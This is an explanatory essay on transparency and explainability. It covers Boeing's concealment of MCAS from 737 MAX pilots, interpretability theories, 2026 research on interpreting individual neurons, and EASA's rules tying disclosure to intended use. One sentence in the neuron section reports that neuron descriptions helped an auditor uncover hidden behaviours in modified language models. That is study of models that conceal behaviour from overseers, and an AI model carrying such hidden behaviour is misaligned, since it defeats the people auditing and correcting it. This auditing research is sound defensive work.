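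Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa in clear weather. All 157 people aboard died, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346. Again a faulty sensor gave a high reading, the pilots had to attend to several alarms at once, and MCAS pushed the nose down, this time on four occasions.

Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS, but on November 10, 2018, four months before the second crash, the company sent airlines a message describing how it worked. At the time of the second crash, MCAS still relied on one sensor and could still activate repeatedly. The message did not make the function safe or give pilots a new cue in the cockpit.

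### How Boeing kept MCAS out of the manuals

Boeing's documents show that it chose to leave out MCAS. In a June 2013 email, employees worried that emphasising it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser, and to use the name MCAS only internally. An entry in a company database reads: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." A central goal of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to it without simulator training.

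On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew.

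Boeing had also considered and rejected an MCAS warning light. A 2012 design memo shows a mock-up of one, and the company later said it had combined the function with the existing light for speed trim failures. In a 2014 email about whether to warn the crew of an MCAS failure, an employee asked, "after all, what would the crew do?" The question is reasonable, and the case for hiding stability control depends on there being nothing the crew would do. The light would probably not have warned either crew, since Boeing designed it to come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated wrongly. But it would have made pilots aware that MCAS existed.

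Boeing's defence has some merit. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress that the company did not want to put more in the manual than pilots would find useful. A US rule also forbids including information that is not directly related to airworthiness or under the crew's control. Boeing argued that MCAS ran in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it, and that the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser covered its failure. Pilots had no need to know about MCAS if judged against the purpose Boeing gave it. This is a problem for any definition that measures transparency against a stated purpose. Boeing also points out that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, and the committee accepts that the company did not conceal the function outright.

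Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harshly critical of Boeing, but KNKT independently confirms that Boeing proposed the omission and the FAA accepted it. The committee found it difficult to tell whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone or simply judged badly. It does not accept that the aim was only to spare pilots useless detail, because the 2013 documents discuss certification, training and cost. The motive matters for the definition of transparency as well as for blame. Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS as a deliberate use of the seeing-through approach, but a designer could hide the same function to save pilots' attention or to save money on simulators, and only the first aim gives the designer a reason to ask whether a pilot would ever need to know about it.

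Leaving a function out of the manual also goes further than seeing-through transparency requires, because the definition concerns what users notice while they work. A pilot could learn about MCAS in training, including how to recognize and stop it, and still never think about it on a normal flight.

### When hiding automation is defensible

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that the crashes show the danger of hiding automation that can fail, but don't refute the seeing-through approach. They argue that seeing into MCAS would have helped the pilots enormously once the sensor had failed. They also speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors, maintenance had been less prone to error, and other cockpit alerts had not obscured the problem. They don't offer a general rule for when to hide automation, and they leave open whether one exists.

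The case suggests two conditions. The first is reliable sensing. KNKT estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor on the MAX failed about once in a million hours. The estimate is rough because it comes from one failure in a young fleet. Boeing had classified an MCAS failure in normal flight as "major", which allowed one failure in 100,000 hours, so the sensor's estimated failure rate was within that limit. The next category up, "hazardous", allowed one in ten million, which would generally have meant using two sensors.

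Boeing justified the lower category partly by assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an MCAS failure. This breaks the second condition, that recovery must not depend on the operator. Boeing also withheld information that would have helped pilots respond. It had reason to doubt its assumption, because in a 2012 simulator test one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years, but the committee found no sign that anyone passed it on to the FAA.

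Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that came closer to meeting both conditions. On the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling aircraft, the function used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick, which was the Lion Air crews' first response. If MCAS misfired on the KC-46, the pilot could recover by instinct without knowing what had gone wrong.

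Designers must decide in advance whether the conditions hold, and they can be wrong. Boeing thought MCAS was safe enough to leave in the background. An alert operator may still catch such a mistake when the automation is visible, but hiding the automation removes much of this protection. Showing more information does not always help, though. The Lion Air pilots already had more alerts than they could handle. Skraaning and colleagues recommend testing either choice in realistic conditions with people at the controls. Boeing's simulator tests did not include the false sensor reading or the resulting alarms, so they could not have shown how confusing the failure would be.

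The two conditions rule out hiding the reasoning of a system like the diversion assistant, because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always takes part in the decision by accepting or rejecting them. Seeing-through transparency suits machines that carry out what the user is already trying to do, such as turning a car or closing a gripper.

### Apparency and the three boxes

Boeing could have correctly described MCAS as "transparent to the pilot" in the sense that pilots saw through it. The report that introduced the word "transparency" was about undersea teleoperators, the field where hiding the machine makes the most sense. In the terminology Skraaning and colleagues recommend, MCAS lacked "apparency" because pilots could not see into it. Van de Merwe and colleagues agree that "apparent" is the better word for automation that people can see into.

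A second word does not settle how much an operator should understand, and there are options between everything and nothing. Skraaning and colleagues describe three kinds of design as boxes and distinguish three depths of understanding that operators might have. The two schemes correspond as follows.

| Box | Operator's comprehension | What the operator has | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Full | A deep understanding of how the automation works | Displays based on the SAT model; machine-learning models that people can interpret directly |
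| Translucent | Attainable | A simplified rationale for its decisions and actions | No established method yet |
| Black | Minimal | Inputs and outputs, with the workings hidden | Fly-by-wire controls; deep learning |

The translucent box is the new idea, and it might have been enough for MCAS. Without knowing the equations that governed the stabiliser, pilots could have managed if they knew that a function called MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor, and that the cutout switches would stop it. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that designers could learn from other partnerships in which understanding is partial, such as a rider and a horse. A rider can learn what frightens a horse and how to calm it without knowing how its brain works. The researchers admit that such comparisons are approximate, and they ask what risks come with telling operators only what they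 need to know. Someone has to decide what that is, and in 2016 Boeing decided that pilots did not need to know about MCAS at all.

The term "black box" covers two different situations. Engineers can model a fly-by-wire system completely and choose to hide it from the pilot. If something goes wrong, investigators and regulators can still trace the cause, which Skraaning and colleagues regard as essential for safe operation. But this depends on people inside the company understanding the design, and the 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Deep learning models are obscure because of their complexity rather than by design, and even their developers may be unable to explain a particular output.

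## Transparency as a property of a machine-learning model

Many machine-learning researchers treat transparency, like the obscurity of a deep network, as a property of the model itself. On this view, a model's transparency doesn't depend on whether the person examining it is the engineer who built it or a pilot who has never seen it before. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a survey, notes that people sometimes regard interpretability, the more common term in the field, as an inherent attribute of a model. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that transparency can also refer to what the people facing a system are in a position to know.

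Defining transparency as a property of the model has practical advantages. A certifier could assess the diversion assistant without recruiting pilots or waiting for the designers to finish the screen, and the result would still apply if another airline used the same model with a different screen. The certifier could also distinguish a bad screen from a model that nobody can follow, two faults that a trial with pilots might confuse.

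### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent, and two imaginary versions of the diversion assistant show how they differ. One version runs each airport within reach through five rules, in order, and stops at the first rule that applies:

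1. If the runway is too short for the aircraft, reject the airport.
2. If flying there would use up the reserve fuel, reject it.
3. If the forecast weather is below the landing limits, reject it.
4. If it is the flight's planned alternate, put it at the top of the list.
5. Otherwise, rank it by flying time.

The other version uses a small neural network. Twelve numbers describe each airport. Each of 64 units, called neurons, multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results. The outputs feed another 64 neurons, whose outputs are combined into a single score. The system selects the airport with the highest score. Training on past diversions set the network's 4,928 weights, a tiny number by current standards.

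**Simulatability** means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A pilot could apply the five rules to Hanover in under a minute. Scoring Hanover with the network would take 4,928 multiplications, or nearly fourteen hours at ten seconds each, and scoring Berlin would take as long again. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, which is still as wide a range as from a minute to a working week.

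He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to produce one recommendation. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings, but reaching a recommendation for any one airport takes only ten answers. A pilot could easily follow the reasoning behind that recommendation and have little idea what the rest of the tree contained.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The five rules meet this standard. The network doesn't, because although its inputs, such as fuel and runway length, make sense, nobody can say what the weight between two neurons in the middle represents. The rules would also fail if the third one used a "weather index" from another program and nobody knew how that program calculated it.

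Lipton warns that even weights with an obvious meaning can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The assistant in the simulator study ranked airports by a weighted sum. If engineers had fitted those weights to past diversions, the weight on ground connections might have changed sign when they added airport size.

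**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the procedure that trains the model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a unique solution, even with data they have not seen. Modern deep learning has no such guarantee. The guarantee matters to a developer who retrains the assistant every year on new diversions, but it doesn't help the pilot when Hamburg closes. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

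### The algorithm, the code and the run

Lipton's senses of transparency apply to a model on paper. The cockpit assistant is a program running on a tablet, and errors can enter when the model is coded or run. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, therefore separates three things a person might know about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

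A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. They understood the function, but the code did not compute it correctly. In another of Creel's cases, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, which no one could detect by reading the algorithm or the code. A pilot could know all five of the assistant's rules and still receive bad advice because a programmer had confused feet with metres, or because the tablet had lost its connection and was using an old forecast for Hanover.

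Creel uses neural networks to show that tracing a calculation is different from understanding it. Anyone with the weights and the input can follow a small network neuron by neuron and predict its output. They may still not know why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed, so they lack functional transparency. The same distinction leads Creel to criticise Lipton's notion of simulatability. If a person needs to trace only one path from input to output, a model could count as simulatable because one bad input immediately produces an error message. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant that the person must be able to trace every path, but there are infinitely many possible inputs, so the person would need to understand how the parts fit together.

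Creel considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people, setting aside systems that are opaque because a company keeps them secret or because their users lack the training to understand them. This is a sensible way to narrow the subject, but the analysis can leave out the reader only because it assumes the reader is an expert. Creel does not rank the three kinds of transparency, and thinks that the kind worth pursuing depends on the goal.

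### Readable by design or explained afterwards

An airline that wanted the neural network's performance could keep the network and add a post hoc explanation, which explains an output after the model has produced it, using a method separate from the model's own computation. Lipton lists several types, including written justifications from a second model, pictures of what parts of a network respond to, and similar past cases retrieved by software.

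LIME, a widely used method, explains one decision at a time. It runs the model on variations of a single case, without inspecting the model's internals, then fits a much simpler model, with only a few factors, to the outputs. In Creel's medical example, LIME explains a diagnosis of flu by listing sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Applied to the airport network, it might vary the figures for Hanover and report that weather and ground connections mattered most. This list would come from the simpler model, not the network itself, and may not accurately reflect what the network did.

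Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, developers should design models that people can interpret in the first place instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In Rudin's view, explaining opaque models is likely to prolong bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

Lipton describes a case from work by Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have received less of the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have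 shown the same pattern. A doctor who could read the rule would probably have objected immediately. With an opaque model and a post hoc explanation method, someone would first have had to ask for an explanation of the prediction for a patient with asthma.

Creel defends methods like LIME by arguing that a full trace of a diagnostic system would be useless to doctors, while a short list of factors can reveal something odd, such as a model that counts toe injuries as a sign of myopia. This doesn't quite answer Rudin, who wants to replace the opaque model rather than give doctors a trace of it. Lipton's point about performance is harder to dismiss. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks, and a hospital that insisted on a transparent model to win its doctors' trust might end up providing worse care.

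He also denies that rule lists, linear models and decision trees are inherently transparent. An unwieldy list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. If the airline kept adding exceptions to the assistant's five rules, for night curfews, snow clearance and sick passengers, until there were 900, each rule would still be a plain sentence. But the assistant stops at the first rule that applies, so rule 640 takes effect only if none of the previous 639 did, and a pilot who reads only that rule will not know when it matters. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a deep network, and those inputs are hard to interpret even though the weights are simple.

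Rudin's advice still holds despite this objection, because five rules are easier to check than 4,928 weights. However, a developer cannot establish that a model is transparent by naming its model family alone, because transparency also depends on the model's size and on whether its inputs mean anything to the person reading it.

### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed fifteen researchers and practitioners who work with language software. They found no consensus on what "explainability" means, and 73% of them had low satisfaction with the methods they used. The sample is small, but Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, make a similar complaint about the whole field. They argue that existing definitions do not help anyone design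 an interpretable model, so they offer a formal definition, which they call inference equivariance.

The definition has three ingredients. The model is a function *m* that turns an input *x* into an output. The user is another function, *h*, that stands for how the user reasons. A translation, *τ*, turns the model's symbols into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for that user if, for every possible input,

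*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)).

The left side means running the model and then translating its answer. The right side means translating the input first and letting the user work out the answer. If both sides always give the same result, the user and the model agree.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts digits. One input records whether the digit is a one and another whether it is red. An output of 1 means the digit is even. For a zero that is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates as "even". The user is told "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is zero, and also answers "even". For the diversion assistant, the translated input might be "runway long enough, fuel sufficient, weather fine, planned alternate". Given this input, a pilot would choose Hanover, and the five rules give the same result.

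The researchers conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because a suitable user and translation always exist, though not every user will find every function easy to understand. Interpretability also comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. Their definition is close to Endsley's requirement that operators be able to predict a system, but it also requires the predictions to be right in every case.

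But the definition compares only results, so a network whose recommendations always matched the pilot's would count as fully interpretable even if no pilot could follow how it reached them. Interpretability also depends on what *h* stands for. If *h* is the pilot's own judgement about where to land, an assistant that chose better than the pilot would count as less interpretable. If *h* is the pilot's prediction of what the assistant will do, a better assistant can still count as interpretable, provided the pilot has learned how it behaves.

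The definition also would not expose the missing traffic data, because the pilot and the software would start from the same input and reach the same wrong answer, Hanover.

### Why nobody can check every case

Checking the definition directly means comparing the two routes for every possible input, because agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on the next case. The number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no feature. The first four of the assistant's rules use four such features, which makes 16 combinations, few enough for a pilot to check by hand. With twenty features there are just over a million.

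Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a picture made of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to what they write, but a computer checking a billion pictures a second would still need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

They propose to do the checking on a smaller set of concepts instead. The concepts have to retain everything in the input that bears on the output. If ten yes-or-no concepts were enough for the picture, the table would shrink to 1,024 rows, and one check would cover every picture with the same concepts. The translation also has to preserve meaning. It may turn "red" into the Latin "rubrum", which picks out the same objects, but not into "unum", which means "one". They prove that checking can take fewer steps than the full table requires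 only if the concepts and the translation meet these conditions. For a model that was not designed around such concepts, the hard part is finding a set that leaves out nothing relevant.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) extends this work into a general recipe for building interpretable models. Training normally looks for the parameters that minimise a model's errors. The recipe also requires the model to be interpretable for a "target entity", which might be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. Designers first state what that entity needs, then turn those needs into mathematical constraints. They can penalise violations during training, which makes violations less likely, or build the constraints into the model's architecture, which guarantees that they hold.

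The main example is a "bounded formal user", someone with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think. A model is interpretable for this user under three premises:

- **Concept alignment.** The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If enlarging a picture of an apple raises the user's estimate of its size, it must also raise the model's.
- **Concept-prediction dependency.** Only the shared concepts affect the output. If the model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background must make no difference.
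- **Hypothesis space alignment.** The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition may be.

The last premise deals with the 900-rule assistant, which is a problem for anyone who judges models by type, as Lipton's objection showed. The formal version of concept alignment concerns only the direction of a change, which makes it weaker than it first appears. A model could treat a longer runway as better, as a pilot would, and still give a different result from the pilot's judgment of whether Hanover's is long enough.

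Barbiero and colleagues also report that language models built this way performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people have designed models. If the result holds for the largest systems, it removes much of Lipton's reason for tolerating opaque models and considerably strengthens Rudin's case.

Both definitions come from researchers who want to build interpretability into the model, but both require a term for the reader, *h*. The same model can therefore be interpretable to one reader and not to another. An airline pilot can apply the assistant's five rules, but a passenger who has never heard of landing limits or planned alternates cannot. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this and say that different premises about the user lead to different theories, much as different postulates lead to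 different geometries. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reaches a similar view from the philosophy of language.

People who regard transparency as a property of models can reply by comparing it to solubility. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and chemists still treat solubility as a fact about salt. Similarly, once someone specifies the user, the model's structure determines whether that user can follow it, and a certifier could check this against a written description without interviewing anyone. This reply keeps most of the practical advantages of the view, but it makes transparency a relation between a model and a kind of user. It also leaves out the user's purpose. The 2026 theory mentions several reasons for interacting with a model, including controlling it, verifying its decisions and debugging it, but applies the same three premises to all of them.

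### Reading the neurons

The formal work mostly concerns models that people could build. Other researchers try to interpret existing networks, and in late 2026 several of them reported that individual neurons were much easier to understand than their colleagues had believed.

A neuron in a language model produces a number for each token (a word or part of a word), and researchers say the neuron fires when that number is far from zero. They had largely given up on interpreting neurons one by one because many seemed to fire for unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use each neuron for several concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a "sparse autoencoder", to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second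 model instead.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative firings as separate "poles". By this estimate, about 90% of poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for part of the difference.

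Another part comes from a different view of what counts as a single function. One neuron in Cammarata's essay first detected the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final list of triggers might call them unrelated. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on where one sets such thresholds, and presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

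Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, came to a compatible conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at how neurons affect the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for two subjects that seem to have nothing in common, a program called John the Ripper that cracks passwords and the Gospel writer John, and each time it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what makes the neuron fire had not mentioned the name. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

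Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder do. This does not extend to every network, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, neurons explain less than combinations of neurons do and are harder to interpret. More generally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

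Checking whether a description of a neuron predicts when it fires is a stronger test than checking whether the description sounds plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model then used the description to distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the parts of the network they studied, the network's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They add that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

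### What readable parts give an operator

In Lipton's terms, these findings make large networks more decomposable, since many of their parts now have an intuitive explanation, but they do little for simulatability. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who spent one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. This does not refute Goodfire's claim, which is about whether each part makes sense, but a person could understand every part of a model and still be unable to follow its whole computation.

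Developers and auditors currently benefit most, because they have time and can search for particular neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the job, and that they helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models. It is less clear how accurate descriptions of neurons would be in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire, recalls that the field set out to anticipate problematic behaviour before it appears in use. High accuracy on ordinary text does not show that neuron descriptions can do this.

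Results from language and image models may not carry over to a small network that scores airports. Suppose they did, and researchers had labelled all 128 neurons in the assistant's two middle layers. A developer who wanted to know why Hanover outscored Berlin could look for neurons that fired differently for the two airports, and might find one that responded to the airline's own ground staff. A pilot with an engine out could not search through 128 labels and numbers. Someone would have to decide in advance which few the pilot needs and how to display them, which is the kind of interface design the SAT model was meant to guide. Even a perfect set of labels would not show how often the assistant had been wrong on similar nights, because that also depends on what happened at the airports.

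## Aviation and AI rules that tie disclosure to intended use

The company applying for a system's approval makes the first decision about what to show a pilot, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects the company to justify that decision. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), better known as Concept Paper Issue 02, sets out how. The paper gives companies early notice of what EASA is likely to require, but it is not law. It lists numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet many of them.

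EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. Both depend on who the person is and what they are doing.

### Separate explanations for pilots and engineers

Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need understandable information on how the system reached its result. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. EASA groups these three together because they all want a very detailed view of the model's inner workings, which an end user might not be able to understand.

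The company has to list the people in this technical group, state what expertise it expects of them and work out what they need. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviours. They can cover the whole model or a single output. For single outputs, EASA mentions methods such as local approximation, which LIME uses. EASA therefore accepts post hoc explanations, which Rudin opposes when the stakes are high, and lets companies reuse them for pilots.

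The requirements for investigators are the most concrete. Recording must start automatically by the time the system starts, and it must capture enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and the crew's interactions with the system. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash. EASA also wants the record to show when cooperation between the crew and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the crew's workstation. From this record, an investigator could learn that the diversion assistant had used an old forecast for Hanover.

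### Five attributes of an operational explanation

EASA lists five attributes for assessing an explanation for end users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. To be understandable, an explanation must be presented clearly and unambiguously enough for the user to act on it during the task.

An explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. This is the objective that ties disclosure most closely to a purpose, since a true and readable fact about the model does not count as relevant unless it helps with that judgement. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which for the diversion assistant might be:

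- the goal of the recommendation, such as landing soon at an airport with good ground connections
- the assumptions and context of the training, including which past diversions the model learned from
- the reasoning, either as causes and effects or as steps with the weight of each factor
- the circumstances that the software analysed, such as weather, fuel and runways
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
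- the sources of the data, so that both pilots know which forecast the software used

A company could supply all six items on the list without mentioning that the assistant ignores traffic. The explanation would still not meet the regulator's objective, because a pilot who doesn't know about this gap cannot properly assess Hanover.

Two of the technical objectives might not expose the problem, even though they seem relevant to it. EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the conditions its designers specified, and to indicate the level of confidence in its output. Because traffic is not one of the assistant's inputs, the inputs could look normal that night and the stated confidence could be high.

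In a small study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two software agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent had taken into account. The controllers saw that Hawk, a rule-based agent, was allowing for the possibility that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. They thought this was overcautious, because "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". The display had let them judge the reason for the decision, as the relevance objective requires.

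In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could not work out why, but they knew the decision was poor. Passing the relevance test may therefore depend as much on the user's expertise as on the explanation. The findings of Procter and colleagues are preliminary, and the controllers were only observing. People directing real traffic would have less time to study the display.

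The second agent, Falcon, optimised the plans of several aircraft together and displayed all of them, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". The comment concerns the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA wants the level to depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system. A novice may need details that an expert does not, and a crew in an emergency cannot absorb a long explanation. The company can set the level in advance, let users choose it, or have the system adapt it within fixed limits.

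Making the amount of detail depend on the user's trust is harder to defend. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while distrustful users may ask for more. That may well be what users want, but the research on complacency suggests that the pilots who most need reminding of the assistant's limits are those who trust it too much.

Timeliness covers the whole period from training until after the event. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system in training and later use to work out why it did something. The 737 MAX pilots lacked this knowledge. Some information has to come just before an action. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation can wait until afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail,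 so the assistant could state on its main screen that it ignores traffic and show the weights only on request.

EASA's one-sentence objective on validity requires the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on the other four attributes, but not this one. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns AI agents in a simulation of UK airspace, treats validity as a natural result of having people assess how well the agents plan. But an assessor could find a displayed plan sensible even if the agent had chosen its instruction in some other way, so an explanation could pass without matching the agent's inner workings.

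### From Level 1A to Level 3B

How much explanation the end user needs depends on how much authority the system has. EASA divides AI systems into six levels and gives examples of each.

| Level | What the system does | Example | Why the end user needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the user perceives or analyses | Improved detection of nearby traffic | No new need; existing design rules are enough |
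| 1B | Helps the user choose | Recommended diversion | To use the output in making a decision |
| 2A | Does part of the work towards the user's goal | Automatic configuration for an approach | To cooperate with the system |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | To negotiate and argue about what to do |
| 3A | Acts independently, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | To override the system when necessary |
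| 3B | Acts without any end user | Fully autonomous flight | No need, because there is no end user |

The regulator gives the diversion assistant as one example of Level 1B. The pilot still decides and acts, and needs an explanation to do this well. Companies are already developing similar systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker intends crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning.

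EASA grades how much the interaction between person and machine will change at each level, from medium at Levels 1B and 2A to very high at Level 3A. It does not measure how much explanation each level needs, but a poor explanation has more serious consequences as the system gains authority. A pilot who doubts a recommendation can ignore it, whereas at Level 2 the system may already have started to act. At Level 3A, someone who has not been watching continuously may have to decide quickly whether to step in, like Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm.

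At Level 3B, the end user no longer needs explanations, but engineers, certifiers and investigators need them at every level. A fully autonomous aircraft could therefore have no explanatory display and still need a detailed flight record. The table leaves out some people who would deal with such an aircraft. A tower controller, for example, is not an end user but would still need to know where the aircraft was going to land, which is why Autoland announces the runway over the radio.

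The levels depend more on authority than on how hard the model is to understand. A neural network that detects nearby traffic can be at Level 1A, with no special explanation for the pilot, because the pilot uses it much like an existing display. Issue 02 also covers only machine learning, so it would not apply to the diversion assistant in the simulator study, which uses a hand-written formula, even if the assistant's recommendations were hard to understand.

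### What has changed since 2024

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and further adjusts the requirements according to their effect on safety. The proposal also forbids certified systems to keep learning in service. This helps with transparency because otherwise a system could change after pilots had trained on it, without anyone telling them.

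The proposal was not yet binding in September 2026. Ryan reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until August 12. The draft adds guidance on symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the end user is remote or absent.

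In 2024, EASA defined AI as technology that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By November 2025, Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, used a definition closer to the one in the AI Act, in which the objectives can be implicit and the system has to infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, the regulator distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which people have written every rule. The assistant with the hand-written formula would probably still fall outside the guidance.

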